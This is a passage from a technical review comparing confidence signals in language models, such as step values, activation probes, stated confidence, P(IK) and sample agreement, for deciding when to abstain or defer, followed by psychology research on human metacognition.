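To test directly whether step values reflect self-knowledge, researchers could give the same partial solution to the policy and to an outside model at least as capable. They would train a probe on each model's activations to predict the policy's success rate, measured from many continuations, and fine-tune a model to predict it from the text alone. They would then compare the three predictors on new problems and on pairs of attempts at the same problem, where difficulty can't explain the result. As in Ashuach and colleagues' study, they would separately analyze prefixes from which one model usually succeeds and the other usually fails.

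If a probe on the policy's own activations outperformed another model reading the text, it would mean that the other model's reading is a poorer substitute for those activations. It wouldn't mean that the activations are secret, because in an ordinary language model the weights and the text determine them, and anyone with a copy of the weights can compute them.

Four studies come close, but each compares the policy's activations only with readers of the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used a model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 reasoning models on hard mathematics. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of failure in the first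 step. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) trained a small scorer on the activations at the end of each step.

| Study | Text covered | AUROC, own activations | AUROC, text reader | Type of text reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin | First 48 tokens | 0.758 | 0.770 | Fine-tuned language model |
| Subhnil and colleagues, 8B model | Whole reasoning | 0.81 | 0.77 | Classifier on 11 features of the text |
| Yuan and colleagues | First step | 0.787 | 0.590 | Classifier on word frequencies |
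| Li and Zhu | Whole solution, compared within each problem | 0.714 | 0.519 | Small network trained from scratch |

The policy's activations lead by the most when the reader is weakest. The studies used different models and tasks, but the choice of reader also mattered within Kirin's experiment. On the same 48 tokens, a word-frequency classifier reached 0.641, a fine-tuned DeBERTa (a language model built for reading text) reached 0.770, and a fine-tuned Qwen model reached only 0.552. A weak classifier can miss information that is in the text, so the gap Yuan and colleagues found doesn't by itself show what they call "genuine concealment" of errors.

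Kirin's study is the closest to the missing test because it uses a probe on partial solutions and controls for difficulty. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a few logical facts and rules. An audit of an earlier version found that 56% of the answers in one set already stated the correct conclusion in the text given to the probe, so the new version used only solutions that stated no answer in their first 48 tokens.

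On a second set of 1,164 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683 using activations alone. A baseline combining the model's token probabilities with features of the question, such as the length of the proof, had an AUROC of 0.681. Using both gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain just included zero. Question difficulty could therefore explain much of the probe's success across questions.

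The probe's score didn't depend only on the question. When the probe compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, it scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a word-frequency classifier did so in 75%, and DeBERTa in 72%. The probe was also much better on pairs where the wrong attempt would state its answer before the right one did (76%) than on the others (52%). One possible explanation is that the model rushes towards some wrong answers in a way already visible in its writing. The same test gave no clear result on school arithmetic, where the probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs, or on a second version of the model.

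DeBERTa's performance depended on how the solutions were labelled. When Kirin labelled the original set by the first final answer in each solution instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. So the study doesn't prove that the text contains all the information in the activations. Kirin doesn't claim that the model introspects either, since the experiments don't show that it uses this information.

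Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest that their probe mainly detects how hard a problem is. On complete solutions, it had an AUROC of 0.95 across problems. But when it chose among 12 solutions to each problem, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. Li and Zhu avoid this problem by comparing solutions to the same problem, but on the hardest mathematics their scorer did worse than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an outside scorer that Park and colleagues had found overconfident.

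Subhnil and colleagues set a minimum lead of 0.05 in advance, and their probe missed it at both model sizes. To test which failures the probe detects, they used continuations to classify wrong solutions. In unrecoverable solutions, a particular step had reduced the chance of success to 10% or less for the rest of the solution. In recoverable ones, continuing from any point still offered a reasonable chance. For the 8B model, the probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the unrecoverable solutions and 47% of the recoverable ones. A system using that cut-off would miss most of the unrecoverable solutions.

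A second probe, trained partly on success rates from continuations, reversed this order, giving the unrecoverable solutions lower scores. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause. But their scores came from the same activations and suggested opposite conclusions about which failures the model "recognises", so a probe's output is a poor guide to how the policy itself assesses its work.

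### Does the policy act on the signal?

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing whether a policy uses a trained step value. They used temporal-difference learning to train a probe that predicts success from a policy's activations, then switched off the 1% of a layer's neurons that the probe relied on most. Averaged over four layers, the policy's accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 75.2% to 20.3%, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. In the layer where they also tested factual recall, recall changed by less than four points.

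Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because these neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. A more basic problem is that switching off neurons the policy needs for algebra would ruin its mathematics whether or not it uses them to judge its chances of success. A better test would be to raise or lower the value and observe whether the policy continues, goes back or gives up.

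Other experiments tried to change the signal and measured whether answers improved. Yuan and colleagues pushed activations away from the direction their probe associated with errors, which raised accuracy by at most four points and sometimes lowered it. Copying in activations from correct solutions didn't help, and in one setting it reduced accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Kirin tried seven ways of steering and found no consistent improvement. But a person can realise that a solution is going wrong without being able to fix it, so these failures don't rule out that a model could use the signal to stop.

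Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied abstention directly, adapting experiments in which animals can decline a test. They gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, in four phases. They calculated each model's confidence in its chosen option from its output probabilities and calibrated it by temperature scaling. This confidence was not a trained step value, and the models gave only answers, with no written solution to score.

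The first phase measured this confidence when the models had to answer. The second phase added an option to abstain, which GPT-4o chose for 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase predicted these choices with a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any other factor tested, including question difficulty. An extra 0.1 of confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

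GPT-4o used its confidence, but not very well. Abstaining reduced its right answers per 100 questions from 63.7 to 30.0 and its wrong answers from 36.3 to 13.4. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left about 27.6 right and 15.8 wrong, only 2.4 fewer right answers than GPT-4o's own choices left. An external cut-off on the same confidence measure should have done far better, since the measure had an AUROC of 0.90 on similar questions. The prompt may be part of the reason, because GPT-4o was told that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

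In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a vector to its activations, built from the difference between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push, as expected if the extra answers were less reliable.

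Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence between the real options and the abstention option, and another 26% to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a choice. The 67% is less informative than it looks because Gemma always chose the most probable option, so the gap between its best answer and the abstention option nearly determines whether it abstains. The steering vector was also based on this gap. The experiment shows that researchers can control abstention by changing the model's internal activations, but it is weaker evidence that a separate confidence signal drives the choice. The second phase avoids this problem by using confidence measured before abstention was possible, though its evidence is only correlational.

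In the fourth phase, GPT-4o was told to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. Confidence and the threshold had similar effects on its choices (1.09 and 1.03). It was so cautious that at 80% confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%.

None of this requires privileged self-knowledge. Gemma's activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, versus 0.62 for its calibrated confidence. The activations contained no additional information about correctness that helped predict abstention. The confidence that models stated in words also predicted abstention in all four models, but *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* cites a 2026 result in which stated confidence failed to guide abstention even when wrong answers carried heavy penalties.

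A model can also contain information that doesn't show up in its reports. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight models in some runs but not others. When asked whether anything had changed, the models did no better than chance (AUROC 0.5007), but simple probes on the activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs (AUROC 0.647).

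Training can close this gap, at least for artificial changes. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report them classified all 200 test runs correctly. Similar training might teach a policy to report its own step values, but an inserted change is a much cleaner signal than the chance that an unfinished proof will succeed.

### Does deferral need self-knowledge?

Song and colleagues want privileged access because it would let people learn about a model without relying on an outside evaluator. A model doesn't offer this benefit if it reports only what an outsider could work out just as easily. Their criterion matters most when no outsider can check the model's report, such as a report about its hidden goals.

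Deferral requires less than self-knowledge. If an outside judge's estimate of the chance of success matches the policy's on every answer, a rule based on either will defer the same cases. A more accurate outside judge will lead to better decisions, even though it has no self-knowledge. It may also catch mistakes that the policy can't, since misreading a problem may make the policy both wrong and confident.

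An introspective observer and an outside model can be equally accurate in practice. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained an observer to estimate the probability that an assistant model had shown behaviour such as sycophancy. When the observer reasoned before answering, its average AUROC was 0.823, compared with 0.822 for GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model that read the transcripts. By Song and colleagues' standard, equal accuracy would still count in the observer's favour if it used less computation. The observer wrote about 1,700 tokens of reasoning on average, while GLM-5.3 used about 6,100 per judgement on one of the tests.

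Efficiency is also the best argument for Li and Zhu's scorer, which nearly matches the 7-billion-parameter outside scorer on school arithmetic with about 3,500 times fewer parameters. The smaller size lets a third party who reads the policy's activations check the policy with less compute, but it doesn't give the policy any knowledge of itself.

For mathematics, there is little reason to prefer the policy's own activations if an outside scorer is more accurate and affordable. The case for using them is stronger for factual recall, because the question alone doesn't show whether the policy can recall the answer. Even there, an outside judge that has the correct answer can check the policy's answer against it.

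## How do step values compare with other confidence signals in language models?

Step values usually require a scorer trained on thousands of labelled steps. Several other confidence signals take much less work to set up, so step values are worth the extra work only if they lead to better decisions.

Token probabilities are the cheapest signal. A language model assigns a probability to each token $w_i$ as it writes, and the product is the probability of the whole answer:

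$$\Pr(\text{answer}\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(w_i\mid q,w_{1:i-1}).$$

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the chance of that exact wording, which isn't the chance of being right. "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer but split the probability between them. The product also shrinks as answers get longer, so 100 tokens at 0.99 each give only 0.37. Researchers therefore often use the average or lowest token probability instead, or the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

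A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. To get P(True), the user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability the model gives to "true". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", comes from a small output layer trained to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Sample agreement needs no training, but the model has to answer the question several times. If seven of ten answers to the pens problem are 23, the agreement is 0.7.

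The table shows the estimated extra computation for a 1,000-token solution from an 8-billion-parameter model, assuming two operations per parameter per token.

| Signal | Extra computation | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | During the solution |
| Stated percentage | Under 1% | Usually after the answer |
| P(True) | Up to about 100%, if the model rereads the solution | After the answer |
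| P(IK) | One reading of the question | Before the solution |
| Agreement among ten answers | 900% | After ten answers |
| Process reward model, 7 billion parameters | About 88% | After each step |
| Small head on the policy's activations, 10 million parameters | About 0.1% | After each step |

### P(True) and P(IK) in 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK) using models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

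P(True) involved no training. Without worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples made it reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for programs and written mathematics than for short answers.

To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". As with soft step labels, the best output for that question is 20/30, or 0.67. P(IK) therefore estimates the probability of success from a prefix that has no steps yet, using 30 Monte Carlo continuations per question as training data.

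The next table shows how well P(IK) transferred to new tasks. One version was trained only on trivia questions, and the other was also trained on arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Neither was trained on GSM8K. A question counted as known if more than half of the model's 30 answers were right.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
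|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia-only version ranked questions very well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always guessing 0.5. Training on four tasks improved the ranking on GSM8K but shifted the scores from mostly too low to too high.

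P(IK) also behaved somewhat like a step value, although its training included no partial solutions. When Kadavath and colleagues added part of a correct GSM8K solution to the question as a hint, P(IK) rose as the hint got longer. Hints from incorrect solutions produced lower scores than hints from correct ones, but still partly misled the model.

### Stated confidence in newer models

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and the three it used most made up 78–92% of its responses.

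| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 78% |
| Most common confidence | 95 | 100 |
| Share of responses with that confidence | 42.1% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy at that confidence | 85% | 79% |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.79 |

A confidence cut-off can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same stated confidence. Gemini answered 22 of every 100 questions wrongly, and it stated a confidence of 100 for roughly 14 of those. A system using this confidence would have to release all 14 or withhold more than two-thirds of its answers.

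Gemini's AUROC of 0.79 doesn't fit the other figures. If its accuracy was 79% at a confidence of 100 and 78% overall, an AUROC calculated on the combined data couldn't exceed about 0.57. The published figures are averages over three tests, which may explain some of the difference, but the AUROC should be treated with caution.

Changing the confidence scale to 0–20 improved the separation between right and wrong answers in every model, but the effect was small. GPT-5.2's meta-d′, a psychological measure of this separation, rose from 1.84 to 1.92. That is about the same as giving high confidence to 83% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones, instead of 82% and 18%. Narrowing the scale to 60–100 didn't help, because the models' ratings still clustered near the top.

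These tests are much easier than the ones where overconfidence would matter most. Scale AI's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, includes a calibration error based on stated confidence. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count more than in ECE. A model that always stated 90% confidence would have an error of 0.80 if it got 10% of the questions right, and 0.40 if it got 50% right. A model's calibration error on a hard benchmark can therefore halve without its confidence becoming any better at identifying wrong answers.

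Asking a model for a yes or no avoids its tendency to repeat certain numbers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished questions they knew from those they didn't about equally well, but they said "no" at very different rates. The table shows the results per 100 questions if each model abstained whenever it said "no".

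| | GPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers withheld | 7.4 | 17.8 |
| Right answers withheld | 4.0 | 14.6 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Wrong answers released | 11.3 | 3.6 |

Claude released fewer wrong answers mainly because it knew more of the answers. Its extra abstentions mostly withheld right ones.

### Trained self-assessment

Park, Meyerson and colleagues also trained small models to answer the "do you know this?" question better. Their method adds random noise to a model's weights to create many variants, then moves the model towards the variants that score best. A variant gets one point for a right answer and another for correctly reporting whether it knows the answer. If only the report counted, a model could get a perfect score by answering every question wrong and reporting that it didn't know. The training raised Qwen2.5-3B's separation score from 0.29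 to 1.02, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.95.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or delegate it. For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, they compared these decisions with other signals using macro F1, which averages performance on the two choices and is 1 if every decision is right.

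| Signal | Macro F1 | Solutions needed before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Best untrained signal from the question alone | 0.57 | 0 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.76 | 1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 5 |
| Sample agreement | 0.78 | 5 |
| Trained self-assessment | 0.80 | 0 |

The trained model wrote about 151 tokens to reach its decision, so its main advantage over sample agreement is that it takes less compute. But a problem counted as solvable if any of five attempts was right. A problem that the model solves only 20% of the time would count as solvable 67% of the time, so a decision to solve isn't a good reason to trust a single answer.

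Training a model to judge whether it can solve a problem can also make it worse at solving problems. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on the "solve" and "delegate" labels, the models kept an average of only 34% of their original performance in mathematics. They kept all of it when trained with reinforcement learning instead.

### Confidence from activations

A probe on the activations avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, trained probes on the finished answers of six models. They measured how useful the resulting confidence was for deciding which answers to trust. If $u$ is the confidence needed to trust an answer, their score is

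$$\frac{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right, trusted}}+u\,N_{\text{wrong, withheld}}}{(1-u)\,N_{\text{right}}+u\,N_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

The score is 1 if every decision is right and 0 if every decision is wrong. At the earlier example's cut-off of $u=0.8$, Reporter A withholds all ten answers and scores 0.73, while Reporter B releases all ten and scores 0.27. A reporter that cannot separate right answers from wrong ones can therefore score above 0.7. The table gives the average score over all values of $u$.

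| Confidence estimate | Multiple-choice questions | Tool calls | Summaries of scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Recalibrated token probability | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Probe on late-layer activations | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement over raw probabilities came from recalibration, which needs graded answers but no access to activations. The probe helped most with tool calls and added nothing for summaries. For tool calls, it was more useful than the recalibrated probability because it separated right calls from wrong ones better, even though its calibration error was higher (0.07 against 0.02).

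### Agreement within and between models

Sample agreement often ranks answers better than token probabilities do. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.69, and the number of distinct meanings among sampled answers had one of 0.85. But the count had an ECE of 0.35, so it would need recalibration before a user could treat it as a probability.

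Its main weakness is a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, address this by adding disagreement with other models. Let $s_{\text{self}}$ be the average similarity among a model's own answers and $s_{\text{cross}}$ their average similarity to other models' answers. The total uncertainty is

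$$(1-s_{\text{self}})+(s_{\text{self}}-s_{\text{cross}})=1-s_{\text{cross}}.$$

The model's agreement with itself cancels out, so the total only measures how much its answers differ from those of the other models.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing two answers from each model with ten answers from a single model. The new measure raised average AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, but by much less on GSM8K. For larger models on short factual questions, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

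The effect on abstention was smaller. With 20% of answers withheld, accuracy on the rest rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA, and fell from 54.8% to 54.2% on GSM8K. Hamidieh and colleagues also found that, on tasks where the models had different strengths, the method penalises a model for being right when the others are wrong. This is a serious drawback for a model that is much stronger than the others.

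### Tests on the same steps

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest direct comparison in *Reasoning with Confidence*. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems in steps and tested how well each signal identified the steps that DeepSeek-R1 judged wrong. Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a signal finds most of the wrong steps with few false alarms. A random signal's score is about equal to the share of steps that are wrong, so the two columns have different baselines.

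| Signal | Mathematics | Planning and general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| P(True) | 0.132 | 0.404 |
| Token probability | 0.174 | 0.418 |
| Semantic entropy, ten alternatives per step | 0.182 | 0.409 |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.311 | 0.536 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| Small head on Qwen3-8B's activations | 0.461 | 0.618 |

The trained step values were far better at finding wrong steps than the untrained signals, which were barely better than chance. In mathematics, the small head, a step value learned from the policy's activations, nearly matched the best process reward model, and it beat that model outside mathematics. The head was trained on 32,000 mathematics solutions, compared with 860,000 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Its labels came from Qwen3-8B itself, which judged each step with access to the correct answer, so the head's success can't be due to learning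 how DeepSeek-R1 judges steps.

This advantage nearly disappeared when the signals were used to choose among complete solutions. Average accuracy was 61.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 62.3% with the small head and 62.7% with token probability. Choosing the solution with the fewest steps gave 61.9%. In mathematics, the process reward model was still slightly ahead of token probability, at 89.2% against 88.2%.

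Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, compared a step value with a confidence signal for deciding when a small model should defer to a larger one. In the step-value system, the small model drafts each step and the larger model rewrites any step that a process reward model scores low. Their own system needs no reward model, and calls the larger model for the next step when the small model's raw outputs, before they become probabilities, suggest low confidence. The table gives average results on three mathematics tests, with computation in trillions of operations per question.

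| Models | Method | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Larger model alone | 38.7% | 13.1 |
| | Process reward model | 40.5% | 10.0 |
| | Model's own confidence | 39.3% | 8.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | Larger model alone | 44.9% | 29.4 |
| | Process reward model | 43.8% | 29.2 |
| | Model's own confidence | 44.9% | 24.0 |

The process reward model was more accurate with the Qwen models, whose solutions it had trained on, and less accurate with Gemma. This fits the idea that a step value needs refitting for each policy. But the differences are only about a point, and Lee and colleagues chose each method's best threshold on the test questions themselves. The two systems also act at different times, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signal.

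Neither signal directly measures how much deferring would help. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) points out that a process reward model rates the quality of a step, not how much better the larger model would do. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) comes closer by training a probe, without step labels, to predict when a weak and a strong model would choose different actions.

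Direct tests on abstention are even rarer. Ni and colleagues use their signals to flag steps and choose solutions, and Lee and colleagues use theirs to decide which model writes the next step. Yang and colleagues and Hamidieh and colleagues include no step value. Davidov and colleagues' probe outperformed the model's own judgment of whether it could solve a problem, but the model made that judgment at or near the start. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) compares signals from the steps with a signal from the end for abstention, but it uses entropy rather than a learned value. In six of eight combinations of model and test, entropy at the final step worked better than counting the steps at which entropy broke its expected trend.

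There is therefore little evidence on whether a learned step value is better than sample agreement or a recalibrated token probability at deciding which finished answers to withhold. The AUROCs from the separate studies aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and questions. A fair test would give each signal the same solutions, the same graded examples for recalibration and the same computing budget. If sample agreement used ten solutions, for example, the step value could score all ten too, as in Uesato and colleagues' system.

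### What a step value adds and what it needs

A step value can give a warning before the model reaches an answer. P(IK) and Yang and colleagues' trained decision come even earlier, so they can't reflect mistakes the model makes later. In the pens problem, any estimate made from the question would stay the same after the bad subtraction. Sample agreement could reveal the mistake if other attempts got 23, but only after the model had finished them.

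A step value can also show where a solution went wrong. If a model states 40% confidence in the whole solution, a reviewer has to check every line, but a sharp drop in step value after the subtraction suggests the error is in that line. Token probabilities also apply to specific parts of a solution, but Ni and colleagues' results suggest that they are a poor guide to wrong steps.

These advantages require labelled steps. The scorer also needs the written steps or the policy's activations, so an outside user can't apply it to a service that returns only the final answer. That user can still ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or pay for more answers and measure how often they agree.

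A user needs graded examples from the current policy to set a reliable cut-off for any of these signals. For a stated percentage or token probability, a few hundred graded answers may be enough to fit a simple correction. Park, Greenewald and colleagues needed far more data to repair a process reward model. A small head on the activations takes fewer resources to train, but its input is one model's internal states, so a new policy needs a new head.

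## How accurately do people judge their own reasoning?

People working on a problem have to decide whether to carry on, give up or ask for help, and they decide partly by how they feel the work is going. Psychologists call the ability to judge one's own thinking metacognition, and they have measured it for more than a century.

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) splits cognition into two levels. The object level does the work, such as recalling a name, and the meta level holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is how the meta level starts, continues or stops the work. A policy with a step scorer and a stopping rule fits this scheme, with the scorer as the monitoring and the rule as the control.

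A system can have control without monitoring, as with a fixed token limit, or monitoring without control, as with a probe whose output nobody uses. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring without control to a time traveller who isn't allowed to affect history.

In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, college students were supposed to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they later recalled only 49% of the items. They may have felt sure too early or stopped studying before they felt sure. Nelson and Narens also report that people's judgements of how easy an item will be to learn, how well they have learned it and whether they know something they can't currently recall are not highly correlated. So someone who accurately predicts how easy an item will be to learn may still misjudge how well they have learned it.

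### Separating self-assessment from skill

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain why it is hard to compare between tasks. Someone who guesses at random between two options gets about half the answers right by luck, and has no basis for telling those answers from the wrong ones. On an easier task, the person has more evidence about each answer, so their confidence can separate right from wrong better even if they are no better at judging themselves.

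Signal detection theory offers a correction for tasks with two possible answers. Suppose a person has to say whether a faint tone was present. If HR is the share of tones they report and FAR is the share of silent trials on which they report a tone anyway, their skill is

$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FAR}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A person who says "yes" to 84% of tones and 16% of silences has a $d'$ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

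Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. An ideal observer uses all the evidence behind each decision when rating confidence. Dividing meta-$d'$ by $d'$ gives the M-ratio, or metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 0.7 means 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost when the person rated their confidence.

The two people in this table are invented. The figures assume the standard model, with two equal bell curves, no preference for either answer and a fine-grained confidence scale.

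| | Ann, easy task | Ben, hard task |
|---|---|---|
| $d'$ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 69% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Best possible AUROC at this $d'$ | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Meta-$d'$ | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| M-ratio | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Ann's confidence is a better guide than Ben's to which answers to trust, but only because her task is easier. She loses 30% of her evidence when she judges her own answers, while Ben loses none. A plain correlation between confidence and accuracy would be misleading in the same way, and Fleming and Lau point out that it also shifts when someone tends to give high or low confidence ratings overall.

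The same thing happens with language models. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5 three two-choice tasks about sentences. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.87 when it judged whether a sentence was positive or negative and 0.73 when it judged whether a sentence came from speech or writing, but its M-ratio was nearly the same on both tasks (0.86 and 0.87). DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC on the first of these tasks than Mistral-Medium-2508 had on the second (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

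The AUROC is still the more relevant number for deciding which answers to release, because it measures how well the scores separate correct from incorrect answers on the task at hand. The M-ratio is more useful for finding out whether a low AUROC comes from poor self-assessment or from a hard task.

The M-ratio can also reveal poor self-assessment that accuracy hides. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (2014) compared patients with damage at the front of the brain with healthy people. A procedure adjusted the difficulty of a visual task until everyone got about 65% right. The average M-ratio was 0.46 for the patients and 0.88 for the healthy group. In a memory task, the ratios were 1.04 and 1.09. The patients could do both tasks but had trouble judging their own performance only on the visual one, so good self-assessment in one domain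 doesn't guarantee it in another.

The M-ratio also has faults. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found that it still depends weakly on task performance, and that a person's ratio can differ a lot between tests with standard numbers of trials. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* (2022) found that it changes with how cautiously people respond. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared it with the alternatives and found none that was clearly better.

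### Feelings of warmth

The human judgement most like a step value is the "warmth" rating, in which people say how close they feel to a solution while working on a problem. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) collected these ratings in two experiments, reported in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*. Every 15 seconds, the solver marked a point on a 3-centimetre line from "cold" to "hot".

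Some of the problems were routine, such as factoring $x^2+6x+9$. Others needed an insight. In one of these, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver has to say when they covered half of it. (The answer is day 59.)

The first experiment had 19 usable participants and compared insight problems with multi-step puzzles. The second compared insight problems with school algebra, and 39 students gave usable warmth ratings. In both experiments, warmth ratings rose more gradually on the routine problems, while on insight problems they stayed fairly flat until participants found the solution.

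The analysis covered only problems that people solved correctly, so it shows that warmth follows progress on routine problems but doesn't test whether warmth separates attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. An earlier experiment by Metcalfe, which the paper describes, gives some reason to doubt that it does. On 78% of the insight problems and anagrams that people got right, warmth rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before the solution. It tended to climb steadily before wrong answers, so on those problems a steady rise suggested that the answer would be wrong.

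Flat warmth also isn't the same as a flat chance of success. Students in the second experiment had four minutes per problem and solved 34% of the insight problems. If the insight is equally likely to come at any moment, a solver who still has nothing after two minutes has a remaining chance of

$$1-\sqrt{1-0.34}\approx 0.19.$$

The solver feels no further from the answer than at the start, but the chance of success has nearly halved. A rating of closeness would not reflect this drop, but a success probability for a policy with a limited token budget should.

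### Other people's results as a better guide

Before starting, the students in the second experiment also ranked five problems of each kind by how likely they were to solve them. Metcalfe and Wiebe compared these rankings with the problems' actual success rates among all 48 students in this part of the study. They used the gamma correlation, which takes every pair of one solved and one unsolved problem and computes

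$$G=\frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ counts the pairs ranked in the right order and $D$ the pairs ranked in the wrong order. If there are no ties, this converts directly into an AUROC of $(1+G)/2$.

| Ranking | Insight problems: gamma (AUROC) | Algebra: gamma (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own prediction | 0.08 (0.54) | 0.40 (0.70) |
| Success rate among all students | 0.77 (0.89) | 0.60 (0.80) |

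The students' own predictions were useful for algebra and close to worthless for insight problems. In both cases, an outsider who knew only how often other people solved each problem would have predicted a student's results better than the student did. (Each student's own result made up about 2% of the success rate, which helps the outsider slightly.)

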